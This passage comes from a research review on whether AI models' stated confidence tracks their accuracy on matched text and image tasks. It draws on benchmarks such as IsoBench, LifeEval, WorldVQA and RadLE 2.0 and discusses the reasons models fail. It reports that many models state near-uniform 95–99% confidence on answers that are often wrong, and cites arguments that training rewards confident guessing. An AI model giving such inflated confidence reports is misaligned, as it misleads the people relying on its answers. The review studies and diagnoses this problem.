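The confidence-to-accuracy ratio is about 0.06 or 0.07 for the first three models and 0.2 for GPT-4.1. These ratios are the best evidence so far that some models state nearly uniform confidence on matched text and image problems.

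These estimates are rough, because each point of ECE that came from underconfidence would lower the estimated mean by two points. GPT-4.1's true ratio could therefore be quite different. The estimate for Qwen2.5-VL 72B is more reliable. Its ratio would reach 1 only if more than 11 of the 43 points of its image ECE came from underconfidence, which is unlikely because the model got nearly half the problems wrong.

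Every prompt also included a sample reply with a confidence of 80%. The sample may have influenced the models, but their average confidence levels in the high 90s suggest they didn't simply copy it.

On the mathematical plots, stated confidence did little to distinguish correct answers from errors. AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.69 across the 15 models, and o3 reached only 0.55 despite being fairly well calibrated. The formulas are not a useful comparison, because most of the stronger models got about 99% of them right, leaving very few errors. Confidence was more informative on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, where GPT-5 and o3 had AUROCs of about 0.8 and GPT-4.1 about 0.69.

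### Two models that lowered their confidence

GPT-5's confidence changed with the format, which makes it an exception to uniform confidence, at least on the algorithm and mathematics problems tested. It solved all the algorithm problems given as text, with an ECE of 0.006, so its mean confidence on them was 99.4%. When the problems came as drawings, it solved 87.8% with an ECE of 0.064, so its mean confidence was between 81.4% and 94.2%. Its confidence therefore fell by 5 to 18 points while its accuracy fell by 12, or 0.4 to 1.5 points of confidence for each point of accuracy. The same calculation for mathematics gives 0.5 to 1.5 points. These ranges hold whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

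The model was still poorly calibrated on chess, and about equally so in both formats. It got 63% right with an ECE of 0.214 when given the list of moves, and 54% right with an ECE of 0.196 when given the picture.

Contrary to the usual pattern, o3 had a higher ECE on text (0.081) than on images (0.037), but its calibration error on text was largely underconfidence. It got 99.3% of the formulas right, which left almost no room for overconfidence, so with an ECE of 0.075 its mean confidence on them must have been about 92% or 93%. A user who doubted those answers would have lost some time checking them, which is much less harmful than trusting wrong ones.

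Some of the reversal also arose because o3's calibration errors on images partly cancelled out when Xuan and colleagues combined the four subjects. Within individual subjects, its ECE was higher for images than for text in mathematics (0.088 against 0.075) and games (0.162 against 0.106), but lower in science (0.094 against 0.113) and algorithms (0.034 against 0.085).

However, o3's confidence did fall on harder problems. On MathVision, a harder set of mathematics problems with pictures, it got 56.0% right with an ECE of 0.111, so its mean confidence was at most 67%, at least 24 points below its mean confidence on the IsoBench formulas. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 got a similar 51.0% right on MathVision, but its ECE was 0.447, so o3's better calibration can't come just from making fewer mistakes.

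Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to o3 and o4-mini using images while reasoning, whereas o1 reasons mainly in text. That is plausible, but they tested only two models that do this, both from OpenAI, which hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to determine the cause.

### Flat confidence when the format stays the same

GPT-4.1's confidence also barely differed between easy and hard text tasks. It got 99.2% of the formulas right at a mean confidence of about 99%. Given chess positions as lists of moves, it got 51.0% right with an expected calibration error of 0.460, which puts its mean confidence at about 97% if it was overconfident throughout. Accuracy was therefore 48 points lower on the chess positions, while mean confidence was only about 2 points lower.

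The results on MMMU-Pro point the same way. Xuan and colleagues gave models these questions with four answer options, with ten options, and with the whole question inside an image:

| GPT-4.1 on MMMU-Pro | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 73.4% | 0.231 | 96.5% |
| Ten options | 65.0% | 0.321 | 97.1% |
| Whole question inside an image | 59.5% | 0.373 | 96.8% |

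GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 8 points when the number of answer options rose from four to ten, but its estimated confidence didn't fall. More options make a question harder without making the picture harder to read. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to state about 97% confidence on nearly everything, and it is most overconfident on images because it makes more mistakes on them.

Xuan and colleagues also compared text and images using Visual SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that they ran in text-only and multimodal versions. ECE was higher in the multimodal version for nine of 14 models and lower for the other five, though two of those five differences were tiny. Qwen2.5-VL 7B had the largest decrease in ECE, from 0.381 on text to 0.252 with images, even though its accuracy also fell, from 45.7% to 32.2%.

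That may mean the model recognised that it was struggling with the pictures. But on factual questions, Xuan and colleagues calculated ECE only over the questions a model attempted, so the model may instead have declined the hardest pictures. This result is therefore weaker evidence than IsoBench's.

The results on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, also need caution. All 15 models, from GPT-5 to models with 7 billion parameters, scored between 40% and 52%, while the same models ranged from 18% to 66% on MathVision. The narrow range on MathVista suggests that something other than ability limited the scores, perhaps the way the software matched replies to the answer key. If the software marked some right answers wrong, it also made the models look more overconfident than they were. GPT-5's ECE was 0.346 on MathVista and 0.161 on MathVision, but the higher figure is weak evidence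 until someone has checked the marking.

### A caption in place of the image

A model can do worse with text than with images. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small, older multimodal model, 4,500 questions about images. When they replaced each image with a detailed caption written by another model, accuracy on the same questions fell from 88.3% to 72.3%, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.088 to 0.254.

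These results are for internal rather than stated confidence, but they show a similar pattern, except that here accuracy was lower with text than with images. Accuracy was 16 points lower with the captions than with the images, while estimated mean confidence, calculated by adding ECE to accuracy, was 98% with the captions and 97% with the images.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the model did worse because the captions left out something the questions asked about. They had an image generator draw a new picture from each caption and gave the model that picture with the question. Accuracy recovered to 84.4% and ECE fell to 0.149. They argue that missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation, and that the model works better when it receives an image of some kind.

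The experiment supports that argument, but less strongly than it seems to. A generated picture can contain correct details that the caption lacked, because image generators fill in missing details with typical ones. If a caption mentions a fire engine without giving its colour, the generator will probably make it red, and the model can then get the right answer from the picture.

Another test avoids this problem by using questions that never had an image. Kim and colleagues compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the text-only model its developers built it from, on school and university exam questions. Vicuna got 53.9% right with an ECE of 0.201, while LLaVA got 39.8% right with an ECE of 0.420. LLaVA also did worse under two other measures of internal confidence, though the differences in ECE were much smaller (on one of them, 0.120 for LLaVA and 0.071 for Vicuna). Training a language model to handle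 images can therefore worsen its accuracy and calibration on text. It is unclear whether this still happens in current models, which companies train very differently.

While testing a two-step prompt on IsoBench, Xuan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL 7B both the images and captions written by people. The model got 65.8% right with an ECE of 0.298, compared with 47.7% and 0.467 when it saw only the images. A caption can include all the relevant information in a plotted function, but rarely all of it in a photograph.

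### Five tasks and several generations of chatbot

Cash and colleagues collected their data between November 2023 and March 2025, so the models they tested are now outdated. Their five studies are still useful because people did the same tasks as the chatbots. Besides the football, sketch and trivia tasks already described, the studies asked both groups to predict nine Oscar winners the day before the 2024 ceremony and to answer 30 questions about an unnamed university that nobody could look up.

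The table gives overconfidence in percentage points, calculated from each participant's estimate afterwards of how many answers they got right. A dash means the model didn't take part.

| Task | Format | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football winners | Text | 1 | 9 | – | −2 |
| Oscar winners | Text | 7 | 0 | – | 7 |
| Sketches | Images | 18 | 67 | – | 2 |
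| General trivia | Text | 15 | 30 | −5 | −8 |
| University trivia | Text | 22 | 12 | 3 | 4 |

Gemini got an average of 6.13 of nine Oscars right and estimated its score at 6.13. On the sketches, it got an average of 0.93 of 20 right and estimated 14.40. The Oscars run used Gemini 1.0 Ultra and the sketches run used Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the change of model, as well as the change from text to images, could explain why the sketch estimate was so much less accurate.

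Gemini's exact match on the Oscars is also less impressive than it looks, because errors in single runs cancelled out in the average. Its estimates in those runs were off by an average of 0.8 of an award. Its confidence in individual predictions had an AUROC of 0.58, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. All 15 runs covered the same nine awards, so one surprise winner could have changed the average considerably.

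Gemini 1.5 Flash did both the sketches and the general trivia, so its results give the only fair comparison between the two formats in these studies. It was overconfident by 67 points on the sketches and 30 on the trivia, and most of that gap came from the difference in accuracy. Although it scored only about 5% on the sketches, it tended to do better on the words that people also found easier (a correlation of 0.52), so it must have got some information from the drawings.

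ChatGPT's results fit much less well with the idea that images pose a special problem. It correctly named 12.50 of the 20 sketches but estimated 16.07, so it was overconfident by 18 percentage points. A newer version was overconfident by 15 and 22 percentage points on the two trivia tasks, which used only text. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was underconfident on the general trivia, where it got 16.16 of 22 right and estimated 15.06, so even then not every model was overconfident on difficult text.

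People estimated their scores more accurately after doing the sketches than before, while chatbots became less accurate. People's estimates were off by an average of 2.95 sketches beforehand and 2.36 afterwards. ChatGPT's error grew from 1.47 to 3.67 because its estimate rose from 13.23 to 16.07. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how hard a task feels, which a chatbot can't do. However, Claude Sonnet's estimates on the general trivia improved afterwards, so this difference between people and chatbots doesn't always hold.

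Studies of images alone can't reveal whether models are also overconfident on text. Two text-only medical tests, one with nursing examination questions and one about radiology for patients, also found high confidence on wrong answers. Together with GPT-4.1's results on chess moves, these findings make it unlikely that images are the source of overconfidence.

Exams that mix text and image questions could measure the difference between the two on professional material. *Performance comparison of cutting edge large language models* gave seven models, from GPT-4 to o3, 106 questions from a radiology training exam and recorded a confidence score with every answer. It compares accuracy on text-based and image-based questions. It also tests revised versions of the image-based questions in case the models had seen the originals in training, a precaution few comparisons take. But the text and image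 questions aren't matched, and the sample is small. If there were 53 questions of each kind and accuracy were around 70%, the difference in accuracy would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way.

### Newer models on images alone

WorldVQA, a 2026 benchmark from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3,500 questions about pictures of things such as animals, buildings, brands and works of art. The model has to give a specific name, so "dog" is wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise. According to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 47.4%, followed by Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 at 46.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 28%.

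Moonshot's researchers also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, and every model was overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro stated 95 or more on over 85% of the questions. Even if it had stated 0 on all the rest, its mean confidence would have been about 81%, so its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by at least 33 points. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 37.9%.

These figures show that leading models were still severely overconfident on images well after o3 and GPT-5 had done better on IsoBench. WorldVQA has no text version for comparison, so its results can't show whether the images caused the overconfidence. The benchmark also involves little spatial reasoning and mainly tests whether a model has memorised the names of rare things.

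In July 2026, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released RadLE 2.0, a radiology test of 200 cases to diagnose. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A right answer at high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer at high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Out of a possible 2,000 points, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models scored 758.

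Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, nearly matching the radiologists, but Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the measure that takes confidence into account. Many open-weight models and models built for medicine answered nearly every case and were often wrong at medium or high confidence. The researchers say several models would have scored much better by declining to answer more often.

That makes RadLE 2.0 good evidence that confident errors separate models with similar accuracy, but its score can't measure calibration. The maximum works out to ten points per case. A model that declined 76 cases and answered the other 124 at top confidence, getting 100 right and 24 wrong, would score 760. A model that answered all 200 at top confidence and got 138 right would also score 760. The first model is right 81% of the time when it answers and the second 69%, so a user would want to treat them very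 differently.

The scoring rule may also reward exaggerated confidence. If every confidence level wins and loses equal amounts, as the top level does, a model that is 60% likely to be right can expect to gain 2 points from a ten-point bet and 1 from a five-point bet. It would therefore score best by claiming the highest confidence whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and declining otherwise. Under the Brier score, a model that is 60% likely to be right would score best by stating 60%.

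The cases are also harder than those in ordinary radiology, at least if they resemble the ones in the benchmark's first version. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, describe that version as a "spectrum biased" set of complex cases, meaning it doesn't reflect the normal mix of patients. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared the models with only four board-certified radiologists and four trainees.

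Accuracy figures on that first version also went out of date quickly. The best model got about 30% right in September 2025. By November, Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51%, against 45% for trainees and 83% for radiologists. If both models had stated 90% confidence on every question, measured overconfidence would have fallen from about 60 points to 39 in about two months, with no change in stated confidence. Reports of overconfidence should therefore include the model's version and accuracy.

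In an August 2026 preprint on mazes, stated confidence was 100% for the models that failed and about 95% for the one that succeeded, so anyone who chose the most confident model would have chosen one that failed. Because the preprint compared different models on one kind of puzzle, it can't show whether any of them lowers its confidence on harder tasks.

### Which studies compare text with images

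The table includes several studies from earlier sections that measured both accuracy and confidence. Only IsoBench provides matched text and image problems with stated confidence for a wide range of models. The newest model Xuan and colleagues tested on it was GPT-5. For later models, the published evidence comes mostly from tests that used only images or only text.

| Study | What it tests | Can it isolate the effect of images? |
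|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues, IsoBench | Text against images | Yes, the problems are the same in both formats |
| Kim and colleagues | Text against images | Partly; captions may omit details, and the confidence is internal |
| Cash and colleagues | Text in four studies, images in one | No, the tasks and most model versions differ |
| *Performance comparison of cutting edge large language models* | Text and image exam questions | No, the questions differ |
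| WorldVQA | Images only | No |
| RadLE 2.0 | Images only | No |
| Lau and colleagues, *VIALS* | Images only | No |
| Michael and colleagues | Text only | No |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Text only | No |
| Cacioli | Text only | No |
| The nursing and patient radiology tests | Text only | No |

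## Why stated confidence fails to follow accuracy

On the IsoBench problems, GPT-4.1 seems to have stated 97–99% confidence whether it got half the questions right or nearly all of them, while GPT-5's confidence fell along with its accuracy. If another model shows GPT-4.1's pattern, the remedy depends on the cause. If the model's computation separates right answers from wrong ones but its stated confidence doesn't, there is a signal to recover. If nothing in the model indicates that an image was unreadable, adjusting its stated confidence won't reveal which answers to check.

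There are four main explanations. Confidence may respond only partly to difficulty, the model may have an internal signal that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, the stated number may not depend on the input, and training may reward confident guessing. More than one can be true of the same model.

### Confidence that responds only partly to difficulty

Suppose a model's average confidence on a task rises in a straight line with its accuracy:

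confidence = a + b × accuracy

Here b is the share of a change in accuracy that shows up in confidence. For two tasks on the same line, it equals the confidence-to-accuracy ratio. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives:

overconfidence = a − (1 − b) × accuracy

If b is below 1, overconfidence rises as accuracy falls, and it reaches zero where accuracy equals a / (1 − b). The model is overconfident on tasks where its accuracy is below that value and, if the value is less than 100%, underconfident on tasks where its accuracy is above it. Psychologists described this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

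For example, suppose a model's stated confidence equals a + b × accuracy, with a = 0.60 and b = 0.3. On text questions with 95% accuracy, the model states 88.5% and is underconfident by 6.5 points. On picture questions with 55% accuracy, it states 76.5% and is overconfident by 21.5 points. The same rule produces both results without treating picture questions differently.

A value of b below 1 can occur even if a model has no general tendency to overstate its confidence. A model has only imperfect clues to how hard a question is, so a sensible estimate of its chance of answering correctly lies between what the clues suggest and its usual accuracy. That estimate will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Michael and colleagues call this regression to the mean and consider it the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect.

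### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, the age-at-death test, to vary difficulty while keeping the rest of the task the same. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then guesses the age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers used US Social Security life tables to calculate the true probability that a guess was right, so luck did not affect the scores. They defined a question's difficulty as 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess would be right.

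At the one-year margin, stated confidence averaged 34.2% and true accuracy 9.6%. At the twenty-year margin, the averages were 80.5% and 92.0%. A line through these two points has a slope (b) of 0.56 and shows overconfidence below an accuracy of about 66% and underconfidence above it.

The hard-easy coefficient is the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. It is 0 when confidence follows difficulty fully and 1 when confidence doesn't follow difficulty at all. The coefficient is close to 1 − b because most models' guesses were nearly as good as possible.

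| LifeEval | Type | Mean true probability | Mean stated confidence | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.874 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.782 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 |
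| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.192 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 |

The average coefficient was 0.73 for the chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence on average, and this barely changed with difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence was nearly as uniform at about 60%, so a model can have uniform confidence without being extremely confident. The researchers classed Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, but it behaved like the reasoning models.

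Some models may have done well because the life tables were in their training data. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and 50.1% of o3's, but in almost none from the two Claude reasoning models. When the researchers kept only responses without such evidence, the average coefficients were 0.73 and 0.20. Only 35 to 45 responses remained for each of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so most of the evidence that memorised tables don't explain the reasoning models' better results comes from the two Claude models.

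Imperfect clues explain the slope of the line better than its level. A model that sensibly allowed for unreliable clues would be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but its mean confidence would match the mean true probability. The reasoning models come close to that match, with a mean confidence of 53.5% and a mean true probability of 54.2%. The chat models had a mean confidence of 66.5% and a mean true probability of 52.8%, a gap of about 14 points that needs another explanation.

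Models were also underconfident on the other text tests where accuracy was high. On school science questions, o3 was right 98.1% of the time, with a mean confidence of 82.7%. On SAT reading questions, it was right 97.7% of the time, with a mean confidence of 75.6%. Every model except Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident on both sets. GPT-4o was overconfident on the law-school logic questions, where it got 36.1% right at 85.6% confidence.

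The relationship between a model's confidence and its accuracy can differ between tests. Claude Haiku 3 was more accurate on the SAT questions than on true-or-false trivia (88% against 78%) but much less confident (68% against 90%). Something other than accuracy affected its confidence, perhaps the number of answer options. Pictures could also affect confidence independently of accuracy, so the tester has to measure their effect separately from the effect of difficulty.

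### Whether difficulty alone explains the gap between text and images

The most direct test adds hard text questions to the comparison. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy text questions, 55% of hard text questions and 55% of picture questions right. If its average stated confidence is 95%, 90% and 90% respectively, it is equally overconfident on hard text and pictures, so difficulty is enough to explain the result. If its confidence is instead 95%, 70% and 90%, it adjusts for difficulty in text but barely does so for pictures, where its overconfidence is 20 points higher than on hard text.

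The tester should choose the hard text questions by topic or by a published difficulty rating. If she instead uses questions that the model got wrong in a trial run, she will select for its blind spots, where its confidence is probably least reliable.

GPT-4.1's results on IsoBench allow a rough version of this test. The model was 75% accurate on the images, and its estimated confidence was about 97%. A line through its estimated figures for the formulas and the written chess moves predicts a confidence of about 98% at that accuracy. Difficulty alone can therefore explain its overconfidence on images, although these estimates assume that the model was overconfident throughout.

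Even where this explanation fits, it doesn't show why b is so low. One possible reason is that models judge difficulty badly. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam on a scale of 1 to 10, without solving them. The ratings picked out the very hardest tasks, but among the rest they barely tracked the models' success. A model that judges difficulty this poorly would have a low b even if it reported its confidence faithfully.

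### An internal signal that the model does not report

A model may also have good information about whether its answer is right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Testers can check for this by calculating AUROC for internal and stated confidence on the same answers. If internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and stated confidence doesn't, the stated number is leaving out information that the model contains.

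Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, ran this test with 100 photographs of food. Each question offered four dishes as possible answers. The test used the photographs both clean and with six kinds of damage, such as blur, compression and low light, each at three levels of severity. Ferdous measured internal confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

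Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. On clean photographs, the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal confidence, but the model got 99 of the 100 photographs right, so both figures depend on a single error. The damaged photographs provide somewhat better evidence. With severe glare, which caused 13 errors, the AUROCs were 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for internal confidence. With severe motion blur, which caused seven, they were 0.57 and 0.96. Ferdous also tested SmolVLM, but it rarely output a confidence number.

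Neither stated nor internal confidence followed accuracy in severe low light. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its internal confidence by 6. The AUROC of its internal confidence was 0.62, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Kumaran and colleagues used simple visual choices to examine what the internal signal represents. In the contrast task, as the difference in contrast between the two patches grew, the gap between Qwen 2.5 7B's scores for them widened on right answers but narrowed on wrong ones. This would be expected if the gap measures evidence, because when the contrast difference is large, the evidence behind an error usually favors the wrong patch only slightly.

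The researchers then told the model to withhold its answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of those it kept were right, compared with 92.2% when it had to answer every time. It was more likely to withhold an answer when the score gap was small, so the signal affected its behaviour. But 91.2% of the withheld answers were also right, so the model was far too cautious for a 60% threshold. It could rank its answers well without accurately estimating their chance of being right.

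The evidence was weaker for more complex pictures. For questions about blurred scenes of coloured shapes, using the score gap as well as the amount of blur to predict right answers improved the AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.07. The study also didn't collect stated confidence, so it supports only half of this explanation, that the signal exists.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared stated and internal confidence on text. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In the four non-reasoning models, the answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the stated percentages. The stated percentages predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, typically by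 0.20 AUROC, while the answer probabilities predicted both about equally well.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. When he removed the part that stated confidence shared with the answer probabilities, the remainder still predicted the decision but hardly predicted whether the answer was correct. A user who reads "95%" as the chance that an answer is right may therefore be seeing something closer to the model's readiness to give that answer.

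Researchers have also looked for where the information gets lost. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two simple formulas trained on the internal activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, one that predicts the model's accuracy and one that predicts its stated confidence. The formulas rely on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, so a change along one direction has almost no effect along the other. This fits the finding by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues that altering Gemma's activations just before the answer, the point that determines the first answer token's probability, didn't affect its stated confidence.

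In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state calibrated confidence reduced its overconfidence from 52 points to under 5, while its accuracy hardly changed (34.5% to 35.8%). The trained model's confidence also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.166, where lower is better, compared with the 0.230 it would have scored by stating "36%" every time. The researchers conclude that the model already had a signal of whether its answers were right, and that training improved how it translated that signal into a number.

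Michael and colleagues found that, for GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, a measure of internal confidence. However, the models had reasoned in writing first, which makes token probabilities harder to interpret.

### Images that leave both signals high

The failure in low light raises the possibility that a model sometimes has no useful signal to report. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See*, tested this on five multimodal models of 2 to 5 billion parameters. They added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs, reducing visibility in steps from 250 metres to about 2, and asked the models which of four objects was inside a red box. They drew the box after adding the fog, so it stayed visible.

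At the lowest visibility, the four models that had been confident on clear photographs were only as accurate as chance. Their internal confidence still averaged 68% to 84%, and their stated confidence 61% to 100%. After accuracy had dropped halfway to chance, visibility had to fall at least another sixfold before confidence also dropped halfway to chance. The fifth model was underconfident throughout, but its internal confidence did follow accuracy.

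But the models did respond to the fog when Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". They began choosing it slightly before their accuracy fell. When the extra option was "I don't know" instead, one model began choosing it later. The models therefore had information that the picture was unclear, even though neither their answer probabilities nor their stated percentages reflected it.

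The models may have chosen the option to decline because they recognised fog, without estimating their own chance of being right. A clear picture of tangled ropes has no such cue, so a model that declines foggy photographs might still answer confidently about the ropes. Testing the option on clear but difficult pictures would show whether the models decline only when they recognise a cue like fog.

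These results also limit what we can conclude from Ferdous's tests on mildly damaged images. A model can have a useful internal signal on images it mostly reads correctly and lose it on images it can't read. The tester should calculate AUROC separately for each level of image quality, because an average would mix the two cases.

### A stated number unaffected by what the model saw

Yang and colleagues tested whether stated confidence depends on the content of a model's own response. They divided each response into a description of the image, the reasoning and the final answer. They replaced one part with a different version, kept the other two, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each confidence rating from 0 to 10.

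To compare the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, they used a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

M is the average of P and Q, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no rating in common. Yang and colleagues counted a divergence of 0.1 or less as hardly any change.

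Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a rating of 9 and 0.1 to a rating of 8. After the researchers replace the model's description of the image, the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.09, which counts as hardly any change, and the average rating falls only from 8.9 to 8.6.

The measure ignores the distance between ratings, which is an important weakness. A model that moved from always writing 9 to always writing 8 would have a divergence of 1, the same as if it had moved to always writing 0. The share of small divergences is therefore informative, but a large divergence doesn't mean that confidence changed much.

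Replacing the description hardly changed Qwen3-VL-4B's ratings in about 40% of comparisons, and replacing the reasoning hardly changed them in 18–23%, so the reasoning had the most influence of the three parts. In the 8-billion-parameter version, replacing the description hardly changed the ratings in 64–73% of comparisons, so the larger model was less sensitive to it.

Yang and colleagues also hid parts of the response from the model before it rated its confidence. Confidence fell modestly as they hid up to 75% of the description and reasoning, then rose when they hid everything. In a third test, they compared confidence just before and just after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". Confidence changed by no more than 2 points in 78.5% of cases, with no general tendency to fall.

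Divergence does not show whether confidence rises or falls, so they also measured whether confidence was higher for good content than for bad. They paired a correct description with one that contained a single false observation, such as a wrong colour or number, and did the same for reasoning and answers. Averaged over the three parts, confidence was only 6 points out of 100 higher for the correct version in the 4-billion-parameter model and 8 points higher in the larger one. The models were least sensitive to errors in the description. VL-Calibration, the training method that separates visual confidence from reasoning confidence, greatly improved calibration but slightly reduced these differences in confidence.

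These experiments show that stated confidence depends little on the written description of the image, so a user can't assume that "90%" reflects a check of the model's own description. They don't establish that confidence ignores the image, because the model still had access to it. A model that detected a false description and used the image again could reasonably keep its original confidence.

A tester can check whether stated confidence depends on the image by keeping the question and the model's earlier answer fixed and asking for confidence twice, once with the correct image and once with an unrelated one. If the model writes 90% both times, the number doesn't depend on the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) applies a related idea to the answers themselves, scoring how strongly each one depends on the image. It then looks for wrong answers with high internal confidence among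 those that depend on the image least. An error-detection system that uses only internal confidence would miss these errors.

### Training that rewards confident guessing

Training could explain why a model learned to behave in these ways. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both training and the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by declining to answer. If tests deducted 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so declining would score better.

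Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that learning to predict the next word creates statistical pressure towards false statements, even before anyone grades a model's answers. Models then continue to guess because they are graded by accuracy.

This argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but it only indirectly explains the confidence they state. A test that counts only right answers would give a model the same score whether it wrote "10%" or "95%" beside a guess. Such a test rewards neither honest confidence nor high confidence.

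Training on people's judgements can lead a language model to express high confidence. Developers train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the language model to produce replies that score well. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research in which reward models gave higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they were correct. They also cite work on "preference collapse", in which a model concentrates its probability on the preferred answer and assigns little to alternatives that may be right.

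Training on automatically checked answers can have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that training Qwen3-8B this way made its confidence higher and more uniform. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the typical spread shrank from about 8 percentage points to 3. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three kinds of training on one 4-billion-parameter model. Learning to imitate example answers produced good calibration, while training on either rewards or preferences produced overconfidence.

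Once a model usually states the same few confidence values, further training may not easily change them. Reward training can reinforce only the outputs a model produces, and a model that writes 95 almost every time rarely writes 40, so it is rarely rewarded for doing so. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to teaching reasoning models better calibration.

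Two findings show that reward training can't be the whole cause. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found that base models, which hadn't yet had any of this later training, stated poorly calibrated confidence despite having well-calibrated information about their accuracy. In LifeEval, the reasoning models, which developers usually train heavily with rewards, adjusted their confidence to difficulty far better than most of the chat models did. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reward training improved the reasoning models' confidence, only that such training doesn't always make confidence insensitive to difficulty.

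The evidence on training also comes mainly from text. Training could explain why a model is confident about everything, but no result here shows that it makes confidence less responsive to images than to equally hard text.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most combinations of these explanations can be true at once. For example, reward training could teach a model to state a confidence of about 95% every time, which would leave its internal signal unreported, make the number insensitive to the picture and produce a hard-easy effect. But some specific claims contradict each other. If difficulty fully explains a model's overconfidence on a set of pictures, that overconfidence can't be larger than on equally hard text. A model also can't have both a strong internal signal and no signal for the same answers.

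A tester can distinguish between the possible explanations with an open-weight model whose developer has released versions from before and after reward training. She needs easy text questions, plus hard text questions and picture questions that the model answers with about equal accuracy. She also needs several versions of each picture, from clear to unreadable. For every answer, she records the model's stated confidence and the probability it assigned to the option it chose.

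| What the tester finds | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence is the same on pictures and equally hard text | Difficulty is enough to explain the gap |
| Stated confidence is higher on pictures than on equally hard text | Pictures add overconfidence of their own |
| Internal AUROC is high and stated AUROC is near 0.5 | The model has a signal it doesn't report |
| Both AUROCs are near 0.5 | Neither measure contains a usable signal |
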